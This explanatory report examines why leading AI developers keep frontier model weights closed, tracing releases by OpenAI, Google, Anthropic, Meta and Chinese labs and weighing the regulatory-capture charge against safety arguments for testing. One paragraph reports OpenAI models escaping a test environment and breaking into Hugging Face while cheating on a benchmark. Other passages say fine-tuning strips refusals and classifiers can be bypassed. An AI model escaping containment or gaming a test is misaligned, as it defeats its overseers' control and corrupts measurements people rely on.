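# Closed frontier AI models, safety warnings and the charge of regulatory capture

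## Open and closed models, and what regulatory capture means

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly keep those models on their own computers and sell access to them. They give safety as one reason. They also warn lawmakers that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and some ask for rules to prevent this. Critics answer that large firms can comply with rules that would put small ones out of business, and that the warnings are a way of getting such rules written. This charge is usually called regulatory capture, which means industry influence that leads to rules serving private interests at the public's expense.

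### What a developer keeps when it keeps the weights

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which it learns in training. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can run the model and change it.

With a closed model, the developer keeps the file. A user types into an app, or a customer's software sends requests over the internet through an interface called an API, and the answer comes back. Every request passes through systems the developer controls, and most of the arguments in this dispute depend on that control. The developer can charge for access, watch for patterns of abuse, block a request, or cut off a customer. It can also fix a flaw for every user at once, or withdraw the model if it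 turns out to be dangerous.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these controls. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reviews the standard safety protocols for advanced AI and finds that many assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. Some of the paper's contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases its own weights, so this is not a hostile account. People who download a model can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples, and this can remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. It can even happen by accident, with harmless data. Fixes reach only the people who choose to install them. A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can never undo the release. Hosting sites can take the files down, which stops casual users, but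 anyone who saved a copy still has it.

In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and many other companies signed a letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They accept that the original developer cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They think the benefits outweigh these drawbacks because customers get cheaper models and keep their own data, outside researchers can look for flaws, and the economy does not depend on a few suppliers whose failures outsiders cannot see.

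The contrast is a bit less sharp in practice. The largest open-weight models take a lot of hardware and skill to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect mostly well-resourced actors to misuse them. Attackers still get past closed models' safeguards at a high rate, and a thief could copy the weights, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed case of such theft as of December 2025.

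Controlling access to a model lets a developer both charge for its use and catch requests for help with a pathogen. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as all still dependent on the closed business model. A company that cared only about money or only about safety would have a reason to keep its weights private, so the decision to close a model is weak evidence of the company's motive.

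### Open source, frontier, distillation

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence says and whether or not the data and code are also released. People often call such models "open source", but that term has a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, published a separate one for AI. It requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and that the developer provide the weights, the full code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta's Llama models are open-weight but don't meet this definition, because their licence restricts use and Meta released the code for running them but not the code for training them.

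"Closed" also covers a range. Some developers give outsiders no access to a model. Others offer it through a single app or an API, or let customers fine-tune it without seeing the weights. This report calls all of these models closed because the weights stay with the developer or its partners.

A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. The models that qualify change over time, which makes it difficult to draft laws about them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a fixed threshold based on today's frontier will later cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Frontier and closed are different properties, though they overlap a good deal. Early in 2026, the best closed models were estimated to be less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones.

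Closing a model protects its weights, but competitors can still learn from the answers it gives customers. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, which takes far less computing than training from scratch. Developers routinely distill their own models, and the dispute is over distilling someone else's. The July letter defends distillation as an ordinary technique and calls for the law to deal only with unlawful extraction. In a statement Anthropic published the same month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that governments should crack down on "industrial-scale" distillation because it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones. If he is right, closing a model gives its developer little more than a short head start.

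### Why a firm might want to be regulated

The capture charge draws on a theory that George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, set out in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit, whereas one common view had been that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Stigler listed four things an industry might want from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. An industry often prefers control over entry to cash, because a subsidy would attract new entrants who would take a share of it. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

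Stigler's most careful case is about truck weight limits. By the early 1930s every American state had them, and the railroads, which were losing short-haul freight to trucks, had influenced some of them. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Stigler compared the states and found higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long (trucks threatened long-haul railroads less), and where the roads were good.

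Heavy trucks damage bad roads, so a state with bad roads had a decent public reason to keep heavy trucks off them. The same rule could therefore serve both the public and the railroads, and Stigler's figures are consistent with it doing both. He also did not think the biggest firms always win. When the government handed out oil import quotas, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest got 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in a market.

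Later scholars kept Stigler's insight but narrowed his claim. A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket lists "overclaims" first among the weaknesses of his article. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in Stigler's article.

Stigler explained why firms want outsiders kept out. It is less obvious why a firm would support a rule that costs the firm itself money, and Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, supply the arithmetic. They imagine one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. A new product standard raises everybody's costs. The small firms cut back, the market price goes up, and the dominant firm sells at the higher price. It comes out ahead if the price rises by more than its own cost per unit. Holding the dominant firm's output fixed, the condition works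 out as:

ΔAC / ΔMC < 1 / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ))

Here ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, ΔMC is the rise in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), and σ is the dominant firm's share of the market. The elasticities ε and εₛ measure how strongly customers and small firms, respectively, respond to a change in price. In an invented example, the dominant firm has 60 percent of the market, ε is 0.5 and εₛ is 1.25, so the right-hand side is one half. If the standard adds $4 to the small firms' cost per unit, the price rises by $2, and the dominant firm profits as long as its own average cost rises by less than $2.

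The strategy fails when customers can easily go elsewhere, because ε is then large, the right-hand side of the formula shrinks towards zero, and the dominant firm has only raised its own costs. By the same logic, a rule that burdened American startups would do little for a large American AI company whose customers could switch to a downloadable model the rule did not cover. Even when the formula shows that a firm could profit from a rule, it does not show that the firm asked for the rule for that reason.

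In 1976 Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but found that people in the regulated industries were sometimes afraid the council would get rid of the rules. He explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) using the example of laws that shut bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support them because drinkers buy from them when the bars are closed. Both groups gain, and the regulators are content because the law is easy to administer.

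Critics of AI companies often cite this story. The Baptists in it are sincere, and the bootleggers' profit is not evidence that drinking is harmless or that the law is bad. The story fits AI imperfectly because the Baptists and the bootleggers are different people, while the charge against the AI companies is that one firm plays both parts. In that case, you can't tell the motives apart by looking at who is speaking.

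### What would count as capture

People use "capture" loosely, sometimes for any lobbying. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a policy outcome must go against the public interest and result from industry influence on policymakers. This excludes bad laws that industry had no part in and good laws that companies lobbied for out of greed.

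In the AI debate, "regulatory capture" usually means Stigler's case, where established firms back strict rules to block newcomers. Wei and colleagues also count lobbying that weakens rules, and most of the 17 policy experts they interviewed worried more about that.

The test is hard to apply, because people disagree about what the public interest in AI is. Somebody who thinks the next generation of models could help start a pandemic will accept much more market concentration to prevent it than somebody who thinks the danger is imaginary. There is also no outcome to judge until a rule exists, and Wei and colleagues caution against declaring AI policy captured while it is still being debated. They add that companies that accuse others of capture often have their own interests at stake.

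### Three claims that travel together

The accusation against the closed AI companies usually combines three claims: that they closed their models for profit, that they do not believe their own warnings, and that the rules they ask for would shut out rivals. Any one of these could be true even if the other two are false.

A company's reasons for closing its models, the sincerity of its warnings and the effect of regulation on its rivals are separate matters. A company may keep its weights private purely because selling access is profitable, yet its executives may still fear what they are building, and it may ask lawmakers for nothing, or for rules that exempt small developers. Another may close its models for security reasons and then exaggerate the danger to impress investors, without any rule having hurt a rival. A third may sincerely believe its warnings and persuade a legislature to require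 expensive tests, and small competitors may still go out of business. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays two precedents from the economist Sam Peltzman. A big company can more easily afford to prove to the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug works than a small innovator can, and the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to exit. A rule can have this effect without anyone lying, and by the test of Wei and colleagues it is capture only if industry influence produced it and the public is worse off for it.

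The July letter shows how quickly claims about effect and motive get confused. Reports had suggested that some American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, and The Next Web quotes Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, as finding the absentees "far more interesting" than the signatories. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He wrote that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". Evidence that a ban would have this effect does not settle whether it was his motive.

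Amodei belongs to a camp that thinks the most dangerous models should stay closed, or at least pass safety tests before release. A second camp thinks alarm about AI produces rules that entrench the leading companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) extends this view to technology-specific laws in general. The third camp thinks the companies' talk of regulation distracts from their private efforts to get weak rules or none.

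## How the leading developers moved from open to closed models

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and promised to share its work. Its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish", and any patents would be open to the world. The founders never promised to publish every model, and emails that OpenAI released years later show that some of them already expected to share less as the technology improved. OpenAI said this publicly in its 2018 charter, where it predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

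### OpenAI from GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI first withheld a model in February 2019. That model, GPT-2, was a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. OpenAI published a paper and the smallest of four versions, but withheld the larger versions and the training data. It feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. It then released the larger versions one at a time, ending with the full model in November 2019, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

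In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already posted their own copy of the full model, which took about $50,000 worth of computing to train. Some people still think the danger from GPT-2 was never real, and others think the delay gave researchers useful time to study how to detect machine-written text. Either way, the delay could last only until somebody else was willing to pay to train a copy, which was cheap to do in 2019.

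OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. It described the model's design and training in a long paper but did not publish the weights.

OpenAI gave both commercial and safety reasons for selling access to the model instead of publishing it, and did not rank them. The revenue would pay for research. Few outsiders could run such a large model, so small businesses would get more use out of a paid service. And OpenAI could restrict access if people found a harmful use for the model.

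When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the method as well. The technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that week that competition was the more pressing reason for now and that safety would matter more later. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly in its early years, because sufficiently powerful AI would be too dangerous to give away.

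OpenAI didn't publish the weights of another language model until August 2025, although it did release some specialised models, such as the speech recogniser Whisper. The new language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, came with a permissive licence. That January, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, Altman had admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. He later delayed the release of OpenAI's models for more safety tests, pointing out that nobody can take weights back once they are published.

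For those tests, OpenAI's staff acted as attackers and fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that it still fell short of the level the company classes as high risk. This is a better test than checking whether the released version refuses bad requests, since fine-tuning can remove the refusals. OpenAI put its much stronger GPT-5 on sale two days after publishing gpt-oss, but kept GPT-5's weights private.

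### Google and Anthropic

In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. In 2018 it released the weights of BERT, then the leading model for tasks such as answering questions about a text. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had responded to competition by telling staff to hold back papers until Google had turned the work into products. He did so a few months after ChatGPT came out.

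Since December 2023 Google's main models have been the closed Gemini family. Google also publishes smaller open-weight models, called Gemma, built with the same research and technology. It released the first two in February 2024, with about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. In Gemma's technical report, Google's researchers acknowledged that they could not stop people from fine-tuning the models for malicious purposes, but they expected the release to add very little risk because larger models were already available.

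A released model's marginal risk is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with other tools. By this measure, almost any model becomes safe to publish once someone else has published a better one.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has never published the weights of a Claude model, so it did not move from open to closed. In March 2023, it wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. It also wrote that it had finished a first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen not to release it at the time. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it tightened its protections against theft of the weights because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

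In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that most customers could not buy access to. It was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to a few dozen companies and groups that build or maintain widely used software, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI has likewise reserved some of its models' hacking capabilities for security professionals it has vetted.

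This kind of restriction is harder to explain by profit alone, because a company that turns away paying customers loses sales. Profit could still be the reason, since a company short of computing power might ration an expensive model anyway and would benefit from the publicity. Restricting access also gives the developer a new power to decide which companies get a tool first, as Anthropic did.

### Meta's reversals

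Meta took the opposite course for a while. It released the first Llama model in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access, under a noncommercial licence that it said was meant to prevent misuse. About a week later, someone posted the weights publicly. Even so, Meta allowed commercial use of Llama 2 that July, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask first. According to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026), the Llama models gave Meta influence over what outside developers built, while its rivals earned more by selling access.

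Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made his fullest case for openness in July 2024, in a letter published alongside Llama 3.1. The largest version, with 405 billion parameters, was Meta's best model at the time. He argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and that closing them would not keep them from China, whose spies could steal the weights. He also wrote that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away did not undercut its revenue, and that it did not want to depend on another company's closed AI the way its apps depend on Apple's phones.

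He never promised to publish everything, and three months earlier he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop releasing models openly if their abilities changed qualitatively and releasing them seemed irresponsible.

According to VentureBeat, Llama 4 met mixed reviews in 2025, followed by admissions that Meta had gamed benchmarks, and Zuckerberg then rebuilt the company's AI work around a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang. On July 30, 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter about the division's aims, that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might soon scale back its open releases.

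Meta moved to a closed model in April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark, the new division's first model. People could use it in Meta's own apps, and "select partners" could try it through a private API. Outside developers therefore had less access to it at launch than to OpenAI's or Anthropic's main models, which anyone could pay to use. Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), gives no reason for withholding the weights and only expresses the hope of opening future versions. A safety motive therefore has to be inferred from the letter of the previous summer, and a financial motive has to be inferred too.

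Meta began returning to open models on August 10, 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, its first open-weight model in more than a year. The model has 30 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on data generated by the closed Muse Spark models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), Meta shrank the model to run on a personal computer, in part by storing each weight in four bits, which helped cut the memory it needs from about 55 gigabytes to under 20. In Meta's own tests, it beat models of similar size from Google and Alibaba on half of about two dozen benchmarks. Chan (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* that the licence was "permissive".

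The same day, Zuckerberg published Meta's long essay *The Future is for Everyone*. His argument had shifted since 2024 and now rested mainly on the balance of power. He argued that people with capable AI would keep each other in check, while a few companies with superintelligence would go unchecked. On this view, the most dangerous scenario was a leading developer training powerful models and "keeping them for themselves".

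His actual commitment was more modest. He wrote that now that the new division was "up and running", Meta would resume releasing "some" open models, and its independent directors would approve the safety criteria and check each release against them. The remark about the division is the closest Meta came to explaining the pause, and it suggests that the reorganisation was the reason more than any danger. According to Nolan's less flattering account, Meta returned to openness to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to reassure its investors.

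Meta also announced that it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, but it launched a better model, version 1.3, before doing so. Constantin (2026) reported on September 2, in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, that Meta still planned to release the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided whether to do the same for version 1.3, which Wang described as ahead of any current Chinese model.

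In October Meta released a closed model and, within three days, an open one. *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, the company's most capable models, which developers can use through Meta's API or its coding service. Muse Wonder Full was close to the top of the field. *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) put it two points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index.

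Riley also describes a safety finding that could justify keeping Muse Wonder Full closed. Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would reach Meta's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological threats. With safeguards, Meta rated the risk "moderate or lower". Some of those safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that catch dangerous requests, so anyone who downloaded the weights could run the model without them.

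The open model, Muse Spark Open, followed on October 15. It has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion at a time, and fits across two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta reported in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had given the model extra safety training because of the open release, and that the model met the company's thresholds for release.

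The most detailed account of its terms comes from Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks it is probably the promised version 1.2 with additional safety training, at a cost of about one point on the Artificial Analysis index. The licence is a good deal tighter than Glimmer's:

- A product that uses the model has to display the words "Built with Muse".
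- A company that deploys the model and earns more than $20 million a month, across its whole business, needs a separate agreement with Meta.
- Users have to accept Meta's rules on acceptable use.
- These terms extend to the model's outputs and to models derived from it.

The last of these is hard to reconcile with the August essay, in which Zuckerberg defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Two months later, Lambert found it unclear whether a developer could safely train another model on Muse Spark Open's output. He expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

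Zuckerberg's business case for openness in 2024 was that Meta didn't sell access to its models. By October 2026 Meta was selling access, so a model it publishes competes with its own paid service. This gives the company a reason it didn't have in the Llama years to hold back its best model.

### Chinese developers' open releases

While the American leaders were closing their models, several Chinese companies were publishing their best ones. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under a licence that allows almost any use, and it performed nearly as well as OpenAI's leading reasoning model of a few months before. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that closing its models protects a company only temporarily, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He thought a firm's lasting advantage was its staff and what they learned.

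Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the model was soon central to a policy dispute in Washington. Z.AI followed with GLM-5.3 in August. Lambert estimates that without Muse Spark Open and a new model from the American startup Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Muse Spark Open ranks behind both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

Chinese developers don't publish everything either. Alibaba has released dozens of open models in its Qwen family but has not released the weights of its largest, Qwen3-Max. Moonshot, much like Meta, has tried requiring users to display its model's name. Lambert notes that other prominent open developers also make high-earning companies sign a separate agreement, so they can take a share when someone resells access. Publishing weights can help a company enter a market where customers don't know it or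 don't trust it with their data, and the company may still intend to charge for them.

The table lists the main steps.

| Date | Model | What the developer released | What it withheld | Reason given at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Smallest version in February, full model by November | Larger versions, for up to nine months | Fake news, impersonation, spam |
| June 2020 | OpenAI's GPT-3 | A detailed paper and paid access | Weights | Revenue, the difficulty of running it, control over misuse |
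| February 2023 | Meta's Llama | Weights, to approved researchers | Commercial use | Preventing misuse |
| March 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-4 | Paid access | Weights, size, data and training method | Competition and safety |
| February 2024 | Google's Gemma | Weights of small models | Weights of Gemini | Little added risk, since larger models were available |
| July 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 | Weights of all versions | Training data | Outside scrutiny, independence from rivals, no lost sales |
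| January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 | Weights, with a permissive licence | Training data | Closing gives only temporary protection |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's gpt-oss | Weights of two models | Weights of GPT-5 | gpt-oss stayed below the high-risk level in tests |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Access for selected organizations | General access | Time to fix software flaws |
| April 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark | Use in Meta's apps, private API | Weights | None |
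| August 2026 | Meta's Muse Glimmer | Weights, with a permissive licence | Weights of the Muse Spark models | Balance of power |
| October 2026 | Meta's Muse Wonder | Paid access | Weights | None in the launch announcement |
| October 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark Open | Weights, with licence limits | Free use by high-earning companies | Access to advanced models for everyone |

### What developers disclose besides weights

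Companies that publish a model's weights do not necessarily reveal more about how they made it than companies that keep the weights private. Researchers at Stanford University and other institutions compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index to measure how much companies disclose. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, covering how a company builds a model (the data, labour and computing), what the model is like and how the company tests it, and what happens once people use it. Companies can submit their own reports, and the researchers collect public information on those that do not.

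In the third edition, published in December 2025, the 13 companies averaged about 41 points. IBM led with 95, followed by two smaller companies that supply businesses, Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35. DeepSeek got 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

The average had been 58 in 2024. It fell partly because the researchers revised the index's indicators and added companies that disclosed little. But Meta was in both editions and dropped from 60 to 31. It had published no technical report for Llama 4, though anyone could download the weights.

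So Anthropic, which has never published the weights of a Claude model, scored higher than Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, three of the best-known publishers of open weights. The scores measure much of what a regulator or customer would ask about, such as where the data came from and how people use the product. On those questions, whether a company publishes its weights is a poor guide to how much it discloses. The scores don't measure how much an outsider can learn by examining a model's internals, which only published weights allow.

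### Do firms open a model once it no longer leads?

Critics suspect that companies give away models only after the models have lost their value. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has come close to making this a policy. It published Grok 2.5 in August 2025, after launching Grok 4, and Musk said Grok 3 would follow in about six months. OpenAI published gpt-oss two days before launching GPT-5. Google's open Gemma models are smaller than its closed Gemini models. Meta opened Muse Spark after it had a better model to sell.

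Several companies have published the weights of the best model they had, including Meta with Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek with R1. Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's most advanced model on the market when Zuckerberg promised to open it, but Meta launched three better ones before releasing the weights. Meta may have planned it that way, or the safety training may simply have taken two months, which is a long time in this field.

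In each of these exceptions, other companies were ahead or at least level. A developer that trails has less to lose by giving its model away and more to gain from the attention. It is difficult to find a company with a clear overall lead that has published its leading model's weights since about 2020. This did happen earlier, as with BERT, but people were not yet paying monthly subscriptions for language models. Muse Spark partly breaks the pattern, because Meta kept it closed even though it trailed. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* placed it just behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at launch. Meta may have thought a model that close to the lead was worth keeping to itself.

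The pattern therefore holds in a weaker form, in that companies rarely publish a model that leads the field. Either a profit motive or a concern for safety would explain this, so it doesn't show which one drives them. A model that has been overtaken earns less, and publishing it adds less risk. Anyone who wanted to misuse Muse Spark Open in October, for example, could already have downloaded the stronger Kimi K3.

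OpenAI and Anthropic have kept even their outdated models closed. OpenAI has not released GPT-3's weights, although the model is far weaker than ones anyone can download for free and its release would add almost no danger. Anthropic has not released the first Claude models either. Safety is a poor explanation for this, and so is revenue, since hardly anyone would still pay for these models. The companies may want to protect details of their methods or avoid lawsuits over training data, or they may see no benefit in the work of a release.

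## The case that dangerous models should stay closed or be tested first

Amodei, the most prominent advocate of keeping dangerous models closed, is concerned about models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or release a virus. The argument doesn't cover GPT-3 or the first Claude, and he doesn't claim that it does. In the statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants every sufficiently capable model to pass a mandatory safety test before release, whether or not its developer plans to publish the weights.

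### Mistakes that a developer can't correct

Suppose a company's testers fail to notice that its model gives competent advice on growing pathogens, and a user discovers this a month after launch. The company can block those requests the same day if the model is closed, but not if it has published the weights, so a company that plans to publish them has to find such problems before release.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that users can trick any model into answering, so Anthropic adds a separate classifier that blocks help with biological weapons. On some models, the classifier accounts for close to 5 percent of the cost of serving customers. People who download a model can run it without the classifier. The developer of a closed model could also drop it to save money, and Amodei worries that competition will push companies to do so, which is one reason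 he wants the law involved.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, applies the argument to governments. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 465* that most plans for AI safety assume a few companies run the powerful models and can control who uses them. He thinks open models as strong as Kimi K3 undo that assumption, though he also expects them to set off a boom in new businesses. He cites measurements by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, which found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The current gap is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards.

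The programmer antirez objects that a closed model is also just a few terabytes of data, which one malicious employee could leak. He thinks leaks are the real danger, because developers test open models before releasing them, and similar models have usually been on sale for some time by then. An incident in July 2026 also suggests that the danger can start inside a company. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. A rule about releases would not have stopped that. Both risks are good reasons to regulate what companies do before release, and Amodei has also asked for security standards, but neither risk makes published weights easier to recall.

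Some people who hold this view have no closed model to sell, so protecting sales can't be their reason, though they may still be wrong about the danger. One is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who also runs a nonprofit safety laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which he chaired, lists much the same problems with open weights, along with large benefits for research, and makes no policy recommendations. Speaking for himself, Bengio publicly backed SB 1047 in 2024, a California bill that would have required safety precautions from developers of the largest models. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

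### Why biology worries Amodei most

Few people have had both the skill to make a biological weapon and the wish to use one. Someone with a doctorate in virology usually has a career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers can't do the laboratory work. Amodei fears that a model could coach an unskilled person through making such a weapon over weeks or months, much as a support technician talks a customer through a computer problem.

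He also thinks defenders would respond too slowly to a biological attack. A virus spreads by itself, while the response requires people to detect it, develop a vaccine and get it to millions of others. Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid vaccines, as evidence that this takes years even when it goes well. Software is different, because a program's makers can use the same AI model as an attacker to find and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, gives the example of Firefox, whose developers used Claude Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If Amodei is right about biological attacks, giving everyone the same model helps attackers more than defenders in those cases.

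*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the companies' July letter, argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. It is about cybersecurity, where Amodei himself sees some hope that defence can keep up, and it never mentions biology. So the two sides disagree partly because they have different attacks in mind.

Much of Amodei's evidence on biology comes from Anthropic itself. He writes that by mid-2025 its measurements suggested models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Other defences have gaps. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study he cites, 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. He supports a law requiring such companies to screen orders. This would help whether or not model weights are public, but he sees it as an addition to safeguards on models,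 not a replacement.

The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that the people a model could help may not want to carry out a biological attack. The work would take months of patience, and the attacker might well catch the disease. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible, but he thinks the risk is serious when added up over millions of people and several years, with deaths possibly in the millions. A reader who puts the yearly chance very low could accept the rest of his argument and still think restricting models is not worth it.

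### One test for open and closed models

Amodei wants testing to settle how dangerous open weights are. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares frontier models to airliners, which a government can ground until they meet safety standards. His July statement applies the same requirement to open and closed models but exempts less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities.

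The same test would still be harder for open models to pass. Testers can reasonably judge a closed model with its classifiers running, because customers can only use it that way. They would have to judge an open model after altering it as an attacker could, which is how OpenAI tested gpt-oss. Two equally capable models could therefore get opposite results. Meta's Muse Wonder Full, for example, might pass only as a closed model, because its risk rating depended on its safeguards. Amodei would presumably say this is the test's purpose. To someone who wants to release open models, the test would amount to a ban on those above a certain level of capability.

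Developers might be able to release open models safely if the models lack dangerous knowledge. antirez points out that a developer could leave certain branches of science out of the training data and still have a model that is useful for a lot of other work. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules, which he thinks may make open weights safer. If methods like these still work after attackers fine-tune the model, a capable open model could pass safety tests.

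The United States can't make Chinese developers take the test. It could forbid American companies to use an untested Chinese model, but a terrorist would download it anyway. Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to work and that China's government would have to agree. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because an epidemic would threaten China too. Without an agreement, testing would improve safety much less than he hopes and would still burden the companies that comply.

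### Chips and distillation instead of a ban

Amodei gives a similar reason for opposing a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. His main fear is that an authoritarian government, above all China's, will build better models than the United States has and use them to gain lasting military superiority or to repress its own people. That danger does not depend on whether the weights are public or whether an American insurance company runs the models. The most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese laboratory trains in secret and gives to the army. His lesser fear is misuse, which a ban would not reduce either, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". The ban would mostly help firms like his, because American companies would lose a cheap alternative to American models.

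He would rather restrict advanced chips. Better models take more computing power, and China makes few of the chips that provide it. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would produce only 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The United States already limits chip sales to China, but Chinese companies still get access to restricted chips. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The controls don't prevent this because they cover the sale of chips, not their use from abroad.

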